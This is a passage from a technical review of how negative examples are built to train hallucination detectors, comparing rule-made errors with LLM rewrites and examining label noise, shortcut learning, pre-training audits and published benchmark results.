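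Removing 500 of the 600 alias swaps would reduce the share of alias cases labelled unsupported to 20%. Adding 600 supported answers that use aliases would reduce it to 37.5%, without having to find the mislabelled swaps. Either change would make "supported" the more common label for aliases again.

### Faulty labels in existing datasets

Label errors are common even in human-labeled datasets. Nahum and colleagues checked 160 examples from each of four datasets and found error rates from 6.2% in PAWS to 21.2% in BEGIN, a dialogue dataset. These are probably underestimates, because experts reviewed only the examples on which LLMs disagreed with the original label.

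Peisakhovsky and colleagues found a higher rate in DeFacto, a dataset of summaries with human explanations of their errors. They prompted an LLM to suggest as many possible errors as it could, then reviewed the suggestions themselves. Of 500 summaries marked consistent, 128 contained errors. They also dropped 181 examples from the whole set because they could not decide whether a suggested error was real. After these changes, 284 consistent summaries remained. Using the original 500 as gold answers would have put at least 128 unsupported texts in the supported class.

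RAGTruth also has missing labels. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that relabelling 408 RAGTruth test examples raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. They also relabelled the wider test set. An LLM flagged 1,546 cases with disputed labels, and two authors reviewed them. They found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original annotators had. This appears to be the same relabelling that found errors in 676 supposedly clean answers.

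Part of the increase may come from a stricter standard or from dividing errors into smaller spans. Still, the new labels considerably change detectors' measured performance. On the 408 examples, LettuceDetect had 92.1% precision but 23.3% recall. It was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, so it may have learned not to flag the kinds of error that the annotators missed.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong training labels directly. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers from three LLMs, with one set of human labels and four noisy sets. One noisy set comes from an LLM judge whose labels were right 74.9% of the time. Two use labels from human annotators who disagreed with the final verdict. Of these, one includes all the dissenting labels of selected annotators, and the other includes a random selection of dissenting labels. The fourth flips labels at random. Chen and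 colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter detector on each set and tested it on clean labels.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| LLM judge | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Selected annotators' dissent | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Random selection of dissent | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

All four kinds of noise lowered F1, but by no more than 0.032, and random flips slightly raised accuracy. Chen and colleagues write in the introduction that example-dependent noise, unlike random noise, significantly hinders detection, but they observed no significant difference between the two in their training results. This does not contradict the alias calculation, because the judge and the annotators probably made most of their mistakes on borderline answers, whereas a faulty rule can repeatedly mislabel one easily recognized kind of answer.

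Noisy test labels had a much larger effect. Chen and colleagues added a few examples to the judge's prompt and used the resulting prompt as a detector. It scored an F1 of 0.692 on the clean labels and 0.929 on the judge's own labels. The higher score mostly measures agreement between two versions of the same prompt. Even a detector trained on an LLM's labels therefore needs to be tested on human labels.

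## What each kind of negative forces the detector to learn

Even with correct labels, a detector can learn shortcuts such as length or style instead of checking answers against the context. Negatives made by rule can be designed to remove these shortcuts, which is the main argument for them, but the rules also create shortcuts of their own. The only way to tell which kind of negative leaves fewer shortcuts in a given dataset is to measure them.

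### The minimal-pair argument

The two bridge answers, one naming Ada Renn as the designer and the other Paul Voss, have the same context, length (ten words), tone and sentence structure. A detector that uses only word count must give both the same score, so it gets one right and one wrong at any cut-off. Its balanced accuracy over any number of such pairs is exactly 50%. The same is true of a detector that uses only the context or other features the two answers share.

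*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark of false citations, gives an example in which the title "Attention Is All You Need" becomes "Attention Is All You Want". The other fields stay the same, so a checker that only looks up the paper's identifier accepts the citation. It has to check the title to catch the error.

The names in the bridge answers differ, so a model that reads only the answer could still separate the two answers if something led it to score one name higher. Corrupting the context prevents this, because the same answer then appears once with each label. An answer-only detector gives it the same score both times, so it is right exactly once, regardless of model size or the amount of training data.

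Context edits can leave clues in the context, however, such as a missing sentence. A builder can close both gaps by combining answer edits with context edits:

| | "Ada Renn designed it..." | "Paul Voss designed it..." |
|---|---|---|
| Original context | Supported | Unsupported |
| Context with the designers exchanged | Unsupported | Supported |

Each answer and each context now appears once with each label, and all ten words of the answer occur in the context in all four cases. Even a detector that adds a score for the answer to a score for the context cannot get all four right, because the two supported cases would need a higher total than the two unsupported ones, and both totals are sums of the same four numbers. The detector has to use the relation between answer and context. With real people and places, the lower-right case is supported by its context but false in the world, so memorizing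 the true designer doesn't help.

This guarantee holds only if every answer appears equally often with each label, and filtering can break that balance. Suppose a builder has 1,000 gold answers, half of them containing a number, and makes one corrupted context for each. A filter then rejects 400 negatives, all for answers without a number. A detector that flags every answer containing a number would correctly classify 50% of the supported examples and 83% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 67%. Removing the matching supported example for each rejected negative would bring it back to 50%.

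Rewriting only the answer cannot give this guarantee. Each rewrite appears with only one label, and the LLM may change length, tone or vocabulary in the same way every time. A builder can make the rewrite appear with both labels by also pairing it with a context that supports it, as ToolHACE did by adding missing facts to a tool's output.

Rules also provide exact span labels, and quotas can make rare error types as frequent as common ones, though an even mix doesn't reflect how often each type occurs in practice. Kim and colleagues kept their error types roughly balanced, and entirely invented papers make up about one in eight of the false citations in their development set, compared with 40 of the 72 real cases they sorted by type. Another 18.3% of the false citations in the development set belong to three types they had never seen in a real case.

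Some of these claims follow from how the data are made, while others need evidence.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Length cannot separate two answers of equal length | Logical |
| An answer-only detector scores 50% if each answer appears equally often with both labels | Logical |
| A program can mark the text it replaced | Logical |
| LLM rewrites contain clues that a detector will use | Needs a test on each dataset |
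| A detector trained on minimal pairs compares facts instead of finding another clue | Needs a test on each dataset |
| Equal numbers of each error type produce a better detector | Needs evidence from real errors |
| Skill on minimal pairs carries over to real errors | Needs evidence from real errors |

### Shortcuts that rules create

The negation rule can teach a detector to flag the word "not". Suppose the rule makes a fifth of the negatives, while only 2% of the other answers contain "not". If the two classes are the same size, about nine in ten answers with "not" are unsupported, so the detector can do much better in training by flagging the word.

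A similar problem has occurred with probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal states. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann on SAPLMA, a probe meant to recognize true statements. They found that it tracked something closer to "true and contains no negation", and its accuracy fell to chance on negated sentences. That work concerns truth rather than support by a context, but a hallucination detector could learn the same pattern. One remedy is to add supported answers that contain "not", such as "Paul Voss did not design the Harlow Bridge". A program can make these by swapping the name and then negating the verb, but the same answer would be mislabeled if it were included among the negatives.

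**Broken grammar and odd combinations.** A detector can flag "Them is 412 metres long" without using the context. It may also flag "Gustave Eiffel designed the Golden Gate Bridge", which is grammatical but improbable to any model trained on text about either. The detector then learns to check answers against its memory instead of the context. Swapping only names of the same type does not prevent this, because Eiffel is still a plausible type of designer. It helps to use invented or obscure names, or to edit the context so that it no longer supports a true answer.

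**Values absent from the context.** If every negative contains a name or number that the context lacks, and no supported answer does, a detector only has to check whether each value appears in the context. Shifting years or substituting new names in the context has this effect, as do swaps with outside names. Such a detector would miss errors that use values from the context. It would also flag "The Harlow Bridge is 32 metres longer than the Corran Bridge", which is correct but contains a number that the context does not state. The training set therefore needs in-source swaps among the negatives, and sums, differences and converted units among the supported answers.

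Rules that invent values can also produce repeated patterns. Kim and colleagues built false paper identifiers from 20 nonexistent prefixes and four suffix styles to avoid an obvious template. That variety may be enough for a benchmark that nobody trains on, but a detector trained on thousands of these entries could memorize the 20 prefixes.

### Shortcuts that rewriting creates

Length is the simplest of these clues. The HaluEval prompt let a wrong answer be about five words longer than the right one, which is a lot when the right answer is a two-word name. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) plots answer lengths in HaluEval and finds that hallucinated answers tend to be longer. It gives no score there for a detector that uses only length, so the plot does not show how much of the near-perfect detection on HaluEval comes from length.

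The paper does give such scores for natural answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three datasets, given five example answers but no passages, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct. Ranking the answers by length alone gave an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored between 0.70 and 0.85.

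Refusals may explain part of the effect, because answers the judge labeled "refuse" counted as hallucinations, and refusals are usually longer than one-word answers. Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions from one dataset. But Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 questions from TriviaQA, where length had its highest score, 0.729, so refusals don't explain all of the effect.

Length is therefore a weak sign of error in some natural data, and minimal pairs remove it from training. Removing it probably does little harm, because these answers were wrong rather than unsupported by a passage, and the link between length and error may differ for another model or prompt. The error rate of a detector that relies on length could also change when the answering model's usual answer length changes, even if the answers stay equally accurate.

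**Differences in wording.** *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval for a simple measure of text similarity. The measure compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. The paper concludes that surface differences explain much of other detectors' success on this dataset.

The score is weaker evidence than it looks because computing it requires both answers, while a detector in use sees only one and has no reference to compare it with. Two answers can also differ in wording because they state different facts. The result shows that HaluEval's right and wrong answers use different words, but not that a model could tell from one answer alone whether it is right.

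**Style and vagueness.** The best evidence that models exploit the style of LLM-written negatives comes from document search. A search model learns to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones, and its hard negatives are irrelevant documents that look relevant. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared negatives found in the document collection ("mined") with ones that an LLM wrote after reading the query and a relevant document. The table shows scores out of 100 for ranking the top ten results on four benchmarks.

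| Negatives used in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| LLM-written | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Both, with the paper's remedy | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

Adding LLM-generated negatives to the mined ones lowered the search model's score on three of the four benchmarks. Training on the LLM-generated negatives alone produced a nearly useless model, probably because training never required it to distinguish one real document from another.

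To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 queries, each with one relevant document, fifteen mined negatives and three LLM-written ones. They used an off-the-shelf encoder to group the texts by meaning. About 24% of the LLM-written negatives fell into groups that contained no other kind of text, while no queries, relevant documents or mined negatives fell into groups of only their own kind. The LLM-written negatives in these groups were more often general background text and more often left out the information the query asked for. Those grouped with real documents more often contained a specific wrong fact, such as the wrong name.

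Zhang and colleagues then tracked a search model during training. At first, an LLM-written negative had slightly more influence on the loss than a mined one (a ratio of 1.34). By the end, the ratio was below 0.005, as the model had learned to reject the LLM's texts almost completely. Any easy negative would lose influence this way, so the drop alone does not prove that the model recognized which texts the LLM wrote. They also report that the LLM's negatives still produced large gradients, the signals that update the model. But in this kind of training, a negative's influence on the loss also scales its gradient, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless they measured the gradients of each source separately.

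The remedy changes both the data and the training. The LLM first lists the requirements a document meets in answering the query, then changes the text so that it fails one of them. During training, an extra loss term spreads the LLM's negatives across the range of similarity scores and balances them against the mined ones, so that it is harder to tell from a document's score who wrote it. Only the LLM-written texts receive updates from this term, with the mined negatives as a fixed reference. The full method beat mined negatives alone by 1.0 to 3.0 points, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the new loss from that of the better negatives.

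A detector trained on human gold answers and LLM rewrites faces the same risk, because whether a human or an LLM wrote an answer predicts its label. The consequences could be worse than in search, because an LLM writes every answer the deployed detector checks, so a detector that has learned to flag LLM style will flag correct answers too. Having an LLM write the supported answers as well, or asking the LLM to match their style as Xie and colleagues did, reduces this risk but cannot rule it out.

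Hedging can also become a clue. An LLM that avoids stating an outright falsehood may write "The bridge was reportedly designed by a local engineer". If only negatives contain such phrases, the detector may learn to flag "reportedly". It could then flag answers that correctly report uncertainty in the context and miss errors stated confidently.

### Do rule-made errors leave more clues?

Kim and colleagues looked for surface clues in HALLMARK. Its false citations come mostly from rules, with smaller numbers from an LLM, manual construction and real papers. They trained a simple classifier on eight features of each citation, including the number of authors, the length of the title, the year and whether the entry has an identifier. The classifier was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always choosing the more common label. This 4.6-point gain was below their 5-point threshold,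 so they conclude that the features offer no useful shortcut.

This check is too weak to fully support that conclusion. The classifier's input excludes title words and author names, where a rule is most likely to leave traces. Plain accuracy can also hide a clue completely. Of the 1,119 citations in the development set, 606 are false, so a baseline that always chooses the more common label flags every citation. The year alone shows that 30 of these citations are false because they are dated in the future, but recognizing them doesn't improve on the baseline's accuracy because it already flags them. Balanced accuracy or AUROC, calculated separately for each rule, would reveal such a clue.

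HALLMARK also lets us compare how easily existing LLMs detect errors from different sources. The models had no training on these citations and no access to a database. The table shows the share of false citations they flagged.

| Source of the false citation | Number | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 410 | 84.6% | 86.6% | 93.7% |
| Written by GPT-5.1 | 90 | 65.6% | 73.0% | 72.2% |
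| Found in real papers | 46 | 89.1% | 97.8% | 93.5% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to traces that rules leave in citations and an LLM does not. This seems to conflict with their finding that the rules introduce no systematic surface clues, and other explanations are possible. The LLM wrote only a few types of error, mainly invented papers, false titles and false identifiers, while the rules covered many more. Some of the rules' errors are trivial to spot, such as the author "John Doe", and others are very hard. GPT-5.1 caught only 45% of citations with another paper's authors and 58% of those with a slightly altered title. Some altered titles differ from the original only in a hyphen or a British spelling, which many readers would not call a hallucination.

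Label errors may also contribute. A later audit found that 23 of the 113 citations GPT-5.1 had supposedly invented referred to real papers, compared with 4 of the 414 made by rule. Kim and colleagues moved these to the valid class, but if the audit missed others, a model that correctly accepted them would be scored as missing an error. The LLM's citations are also not clearly more realistic than the rule-made ones, since all three models caught real-world false citations at rates closer to those for the rule-made ones.

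In the public data, 79% of real false citations have more than one wrong field, compared with 13% of those made by simple rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 95.2% of false citations with several wrong fields and 87.7% of those with one. This fits the idea that single changes make harder negatives, but a training set of single changes can differ from real errors.

HALLMARK therefore doesn't establish that rule-generated negatives contain more clues than LLM-generated ones. It also tests models' knowledge of the literature, whereas a hallucination detector is given the relevant text.

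Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested training on rule-made errors more directly, but their results are too inconsistent to settle the question. They corrupted responses by swapping entities, altering numbers, flipping negations and violating boundaries, then trained a probe on the difference between Llama-3.3-70B's internal states for the original and the corrupted response. On RAGTruth, the probe's AUROC was 0.57 when trained on errors from all four rules and between 0.53 and 0.54 when trained on errors from only one.

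The paper uses 500 RAGTruth examples and describes setting aside a fifth of each dataset for testing. With about 100 test examples, the standard error would be roughly 0.06, so an AUROC of 0.57 is hard to distinguish from guessing. The reported results are also inconsistent. For the same probe, one table gives an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while another gives 0.71. On HaluEval, the two figures are 0.54 and 0.97. The text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the main table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. Given the small test set and these inconsistencies, the results are not good evidence for or against rules.

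### An audit to run before training

Four quick checks can find most of these shortcuts before a builder trains the final detector. Human-labelled data need these checks too. On RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* tested a classifier that flags every business description and nothing else, and it reached an AUROC of 0.712. The two versions of ReDeEP, a method that analyses the model's attention and internal states, scored 0.733 and 0.746. Within individual tasks, the first version scored only between 0.395 and 0.636. The paper recommends comparing every detector with simple baselines like this one and testing it on a different dataset from the one used to train it.

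| Check | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC close to the full detector's |
| Length only | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC far from 0.5 in either direction |
| Shuffled contexts | The detector flags nearly every answer | It still passes many gold answers |
| Another generator's negatives | Little change in the score | A large drop, although a detector trained on those negatives does well |

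An answer-only check involves training a small detector on examples without their context and testing it on held-out examples, also without context. The context has to be removed during training too, because a detector trained with context may behave unpredictably without it. If the answers contain no clues to the label, the AUROC should be between about 0.46 and 0.54 with 500 supported and 500 unsupported test examples. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's translation data failed this kind of check.

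A high score can come from the wording or from world knowledge. Repeating the check with a simple classifier that counts words and has no pretrained knowledge can help tell which. If that classifier also scores well, its most heavily weighted words are worth checking, and will often include "not", "reportedly" or a particular prefix. If only the pretrained model scores well, it may be using world knowledge to identify false statements, although it could also be using word order or grammar. In either case, separate scores for each rule or error type are useful because an average can hide one bad rule.

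When negatives come from context edits, each answer appears in two examples with opposite labels, and both examples should go in the same data split. Otherwise, an answer-only model can memorize the answer's label in training and apply it to the other example in the test set, where it is wrong. A test score well below 0.5 for the answer-only model is a sign that this has happened.

The **length-only check** needs no training. The builder ranks the answers by word count and calculates the AUROC. A score of 0.3 is as much of a warning as 0.7, because it means the unsupported answers are usually shorter. The builder then does the same with the length of the context, which sentence deletion can change. If an LLM's rewrites fail, the builder can discard the pairs with the largest length differences or ask for new rewrites with a stricter limit. The scores of 0.64 to 0.73 on natural answers show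 that some difference can be realistic, but they are not a target.

In the shuffled-context test, the ordinary detector is trained with the correct contexts, then tested with each answer paired with another example's context. These contexts should support almost none of the answers, so the detector should flag the gold answers as well as the negatives. If it still passes 70% of the gold answers, its decisions depend mostly on the answers' wording.

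Random contexts make this test easy to pass, because the answer and context share so few words that a detector can succeed just by counting them. A harder version uses a context about a similar subject, such as the passage on the Tarrant Bridge for a question about the Harlow Bridge. Even this version cannot show that the detector connects each fact to the right subject. To test that, the builder can pair each of two answers with each of two contexts and count how often the detector gets all four pairs right. Guessing would get all four right about 6% of the time.

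One test is to have a second LLM rewrite the same gold answers with the same prompt, then run the detector on the results. If the detector does worse, it may have learned the first LLM's habits, or the second LLM's errors may be harder to detect. Such differences in difficulty can be large. When Kim and colleagues tested ChatGPT citations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the false ones from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4, although it had not trained on either set.

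Training another detector on the second LLM's negatives and testing it on held-out examples from the same source can separate the two explanations. If it scores well where the first detector failed, the errors are learnable and the first detector probably relied on patterns specific to the LLM that generated its negatives. The second detector could be relying on such patterns too, so it should also pass the answer-only check. If both detectors score poorly, the errors are probably harder to detect or the labels are wrong.

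The same problem can appear with natural answers. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition on detecting hallucinations in Arabic, reports that its baseline detectors did worse on answers from language models whose answers were not in the training data. These baselines received only the question and the answer, so they had no context to check the answer against and had to rely on its wording and what they had learned in training.

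For programmatic negatives, the equivalent test is to leave one rule out of training and test on it. A low score is harder to interpret here, because the detector may never have seen that kind of error. A more informative test keeps the kind of error the same and changes how the program makes it, for example by training on names from one list and testing on names from another. If the score falls sharply, the detector has probably memorized the training list.

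## How detectors trained on each kind perform on real errors

A detector can pass every check on its training data and still miss the errors that models make in use, so it must be tested on those errors. Most controlled tests of this kind date from 2021 to 2024 and use news summaries or dialogue. Few directly compare negatives made by fixed rules with negatives rewritten by LLMs.

### Goyal and Durrett's two training sets

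In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared two ways to make training data without human labels. The first applies FactCC's rules. For CNN/Daily Mail, they used 50,000 of the original FactCC examples, enough to match the published detector. For XSum, they applied the same rules to a similar number of gold summaries.

The second method uses a paraphrasing model, which ranks its rewordings of a gold summary from most to least probable. Goyal and Durrett took the tenth-ranked one, assuming it was more likely to contain a mistake than the first, and labelled any new information in it as unsupported. A tenth-ranked paraphrase of the bridge answer might claim that Ada Renn "built" the bridge (an invented example). The model makes these errors without being told to, but it is a paraphraser rather than a summarizer. This method produced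 40,000 examples for each news source.

They trained three detectors on each set, all based on ELECTRA, a text encoder with 110 million parameters. One classifies the summary as a whole. Another, called DAE, checks each grammatical link between two words, such as the one between "designed" and "Ada Renn", and flags the summary if any link lacks support. The third is a version of DAE trained only on whole-summary labels. The table gives the range over the three detectors, and the figures for real errors are balanced accuracy.

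| Training data | Test summaries | Held-out examples made the same way | Real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | CNN/Daily Mail | 94.8–96.4% | 72.3–76.7% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | CNN/Daily Mail | 91.2–97.8% | 64.4–72.1% |
| Rules | XSum | 94.3–96.1% | 50.9–53.6% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | XSum | 95.9–97.9% | 51.6–54.2% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, training on rule-generated errors worked slightly better than training on paraphrases. The gap is uncertain because only 14% of the summaries in the matching validation set contain an error, and if the test set is similar, only about 70 of its 503 summaries do. On XSum, neither method did clearly better than guessing. Scores on held-out created errors were above 90% in all cases and did not reflect this difference between the two news sources.

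Goyal and Durrett also tracked the CNN/Daily Mail detectors during training. Accuracy on held-out synthetic errors rose steadily, while accuracy on real summaries fluctuated, more so with the rule-made data. A builder therefore can't use accuracy on synthetic errors to decide when to stop training. Goyal and Durrett chose checkpoints with a human-labelled validation set, so even these detectors needed some human labels.

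### Why XSum defeats the rules

To explain the gap, the two authors sorted the errors in 100 XSum summaries by BART, a strong summarizer of the time, and in 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries from ten models. They also sorted the created errors. When both annotated the same 50 summaries, they agreed on what counted as an error 74% of the time.

On XSum, 60% of BART's errors added information that the article lacked. BART learns to do this from the dataset, which uses the first sentence of a BBC article as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts that the rest doesn't repeat. An earlier study that Goyal and Durrett cite found unsupported or false content in about 75% of XSum's gold summaries. The other 40% of BART's errors garbled material from the article, often by combining distant parts of it.

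CNN/Daily Mail summarizers rarely added information. Most of their errors came from compressing or joining sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in hospital after a trip there. Every name in that summary is correct, but the connection between the facts is wrong.

FactCC's rules add no new details and produce few errors about events, almost all of which came from pronoun swaps. The rules suit CNN/Daily Mail better mainly because its summarizers also rearrange material already in the article.

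The gold summaries probably caused a second problem. When rules are applied to XSum's gold summaries, the unaltered ones become the supported examples, although most of them contain unsupported content. The detector then learns to accept added details, which is the error it has to catch. This can't be the whole explanation, because the published FactCC also reached only 54.11% on XSum, and its supported examples came from the articles themselves.

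The same three detectors did much better when Goyal and Durrett trained them on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries. The detector trained on whole-summary verdicts scored 65.6%, the weaker version of DAE scored 70.9%, and the full DAE, which used the annotators' span labels, scored 78.7%. Exact spans therefore improved the score by as much as 13 points when the errors were real. The rule-made data also had exact spans, but DAE scored only 51.2% on XSum when trained on it.

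The human labels also transferred between summarizers. For each of four XSum summarizers, Goyal and Durrett trained one detector with some of that summarizer's output and one without it. The scores differed by at most 2.7 points, and in three of the four cases the detector trained without it did better. But the best detector trained on human-labelled XSum data reached only 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, far below the 76.7% reached by training on rule-generated errors. Real errors from a different dataset can therefore be worse training data than artificial errors that suit the target dataset.

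### TrueTeacher's controlled comparison

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) kept more conditions equal. They trained T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, separately on 100,000 examples from each of five methods. Each set was based on CNN/Daily Mail articles and had equal numbers of supported and unsupported summaries.

- FactCC applies its rules to sentences from the article.
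- DocNLI replaces words and names in gold summaries.
- FactEdit masks a phrase in a gold summary and has a small language model fill the gap with one of its less likely guesses.
- Falsesum is the gap-filling method of Utama and colleagues.
- TrueTeacher corrupts nothing. Five sizes of T5 summarize the articles, and FLAN-PaLM, an LLM with 540 billion parameters, judges whether the article supports each summary.

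The baseline used only ANLI, a dataset of claims that people wrote to fool inference models. Gekhman and colleagues tested every detector on human-labelled summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles (in-domain) and XSum articles (out-of-domain). The scores are AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Training data | In-domain | In-domain, with ANLI added | Out-of-domain | Out-of-domain, with ANLI added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
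| ANLI alone | 81.1 | | 85.0 | |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 84.2 | 65.1 | 81.3 |
| DocNLI | 81.7 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| FactEdit | 80.7 | 83.0 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 87.8 | 69.7 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 86.0 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, training on FactCC's data gave no better results than training on ANLI, while Falsesum's data scored six points higher. On XSum, all four corruption methods scored below ANLI alone, FactCC by 19.9 points and Falsesum by 15.3. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that some methods overfit to the articles used to make the data. The different error types on XSum could also explain the lower scores, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

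A larger detector did not solve the problem. T5-11B is 100 times the size of Goyal and Durrett's ELECTRA model, and one of the out-of-domain test sets comes from the same collection of XSum summaries that they used. On that set, T5-11B had an AUROC of only 55.0 when trained on FactCC's data and 53.9 when trained on Falsesum's, so having a small language model write the errors did not help either. Training on ANLI alone gave 73.9.

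Adding ANLI to FactCC's data raised the out-of-domain score by 16.2 points, compared with only 5.7 for Falsesum's. With ANLI added, FactCC's rule-based data beat Falsesum's on XSum (81.3 to 75.4) but lost on CNN/Daily Mail (84.2 to 87.8). ANLI may help because it includes many claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts, which rules rarely produce. The benefit also depended on the detector's size. With T5-base, a much smaller version of the model, adding ANLI to FactCC's data lowered the out-of-domain score from 68.5 to 67.2.

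TrueTeacher was the only method that beat ANLI on both sets of articles. T5-11B trained on ANLI and the full TrueTeacher dataset of about 1.4 million examples averaged 87.8 over the five benchmark datasets, compared with 84.9 for FLAN-PaLM, which had labeled the TrueTeacher examples. "Out-of-domain" is not quite accurate for TrueTeacher, because Gekhman and colleagues trained its five summarizers on XSum and then ran them on CNN/Daily Mail articles. The detector was therefore trained on XSum-style summaries, though not XSum articles, an advantage the other methods didn't have.

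TrueTeacher's success is also not evidence that LLM rewriting works, because its negatives are errors that T5 summarizers made without being asked to. FLAN-PaLM only labelled the summaries, by answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether the article supported them. Most of the negatives came from weak summarizers. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the summaries from the smallest T5 as unsupported and 14% of those from the largest, so getting enough negatives takes either weak models or many more summaries from strong ones.

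### Better text or better labels?

TrueTeacher differs from Falsesum in both its summaries and its labels. To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues relabelled Falsesum's examples with FLAN-PaLM and, in another test, added wrong labels to TrueTeacher's data to match Falsesum's label accuracy. They estimated that accuracy at 83.5% from the earlier human check of Falsesum's negatives. TrueTeacher's labels matched expert judgements on 89 of 100 examples, so the researchers randomly flipped enough labels to add another 5.5% of errors. All the training sets in the table include ANLI, and the scores are averages over the benchmark's five summarization datasets.

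| Summaries | Labels | T5-11B | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | Falsesum's own | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Falsesum | FLAN-PaLM | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| TrueTeacher | FLAN-PaLM, with extra errors | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| TrueTeacher | FLAN-PaLM | 86.4 | 81.9 |

With T5-11B, relabelling the Falsesum examples alone closed 4.5 points of the 5.6-point gap with TrueTeacher, so corrupted summaries with good labels were almost as useful as summaries with natural errors. This is encouraging for synthetic negatives in general, but nobody repeated the experiment with FactCC's rule-generated examples.

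Better text gave a similar gain of 4.7 points at roughly equal label accuracy. This figure is probably too high, because random flips do less harm than a method's systematic mistakes. The 83.5% estimate also covers only Falsesum's negatives, not the gold summaries in its supported class.

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the label problem with one randomly chosen article, about a firetruck that sank into a "water-logged sinkhole". Only one of DocNLI's four edits, changing "morning" to "night", introduced an error. Falsesum generated the claim that water nearly swallowed the truck, which the article supports. Gekhman and colleagues count FactCC's change from "firetruck" to "fire engine" as a successful error, although most readers would consider them the same thing.

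More filtering did not improve the detector. Gekhman and colleagues prompted FLAN-PaLM to confirm each summary it had accepted, and dropped those it did not confirm. This removed 15% of the data and raised label accuracy by about 5%, but the detector's score went from 86.4 to 86.0. Label accuracy seems to matter less once most labels are correct.

### Entity changes against rewriting in dialogue

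Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, came closer to comparing detectors trained on rule-based and LLM-rewritten negatives on real errors. They gave GPT-4 a short list of facts and had it write replies in conversations about topics such as films. Crowd workers judged whether each of 402 replies was supported by the facts and the earlier conversation. The 312 replies with the clearest labels became the test set.

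They trained T5-base (223 million parameters) on three kinds of data. FADE alters entities in human-written replies. HaluEval's negatives are ChatGPT's rewrites of human replies. In their own method, GPT-4 rewrites each of its own replies twice, once to make it faithful to the facts and once to make it unfaithful, without being given a list of error types. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported replies.

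| Training data | Macro-F1 on GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|
| FADE | 0.625 |
| HaluEval | 0.702 |
| GPT-4's rewrites of its own replies | 0.762 |

Detectors trained on rewritten negatives outscored those trained on entity changes, by 0.077 for HaluEval and 0.137 for the new method. With 312 test replies, the 0.077 gap could be partly chance. The best detector not trained on such data scored 0.687.

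The three sets also differ in their supported examples. FADE and HaluEval used human replies, while the new method used GPT-4's faithful rewrites, which look more like the test replies. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these rewrites with GPT-4's unedited replies, the score fell to 0.683, below HaluEval's. Much of the new method's advantage therefore depended on its supported examples, not its negatives. Part of the drop must come from wrong labels, since only 41 of 100 sampled unedited replies were faithful.

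In the same sample, only 51% of the rewrites labeled "supported" were actually faithful, whereas 95% of the deliberately unfaithful rewrites were valid negatives. The detector trained on these rewrites still scored highest. It may have learned to rank the two rewrites of each reply correctly despite the wrong labels, because they still differ in how far they go beyond the facts.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the errors by pattern. One pattern is the added attribute, a description that is not in the facts, such as calling a film "gripping".

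| Pattern | GPT-4's real errors | GPT-4's rewrites | HaluEval | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute added to an entity | 54.0% | 53.0% | 43.5% | 15.6% |
| New entity added | 5.0% | 16.0% | 37.0% | 67.5% |
| Relation added or changed | 7.0% | 22.0% | 15.0% | 9.9% |
| None of the listed patterns | 31.0% | 5.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |

Detectors scored better the closer their training set's mix of errors was to the real one. Three training sets are too few to establish a rule, but the order agrees with what Goyal and Durrett found for summaries. Almost a third of the real errors fit none of the patterns, so even the best set covers them incompletely.

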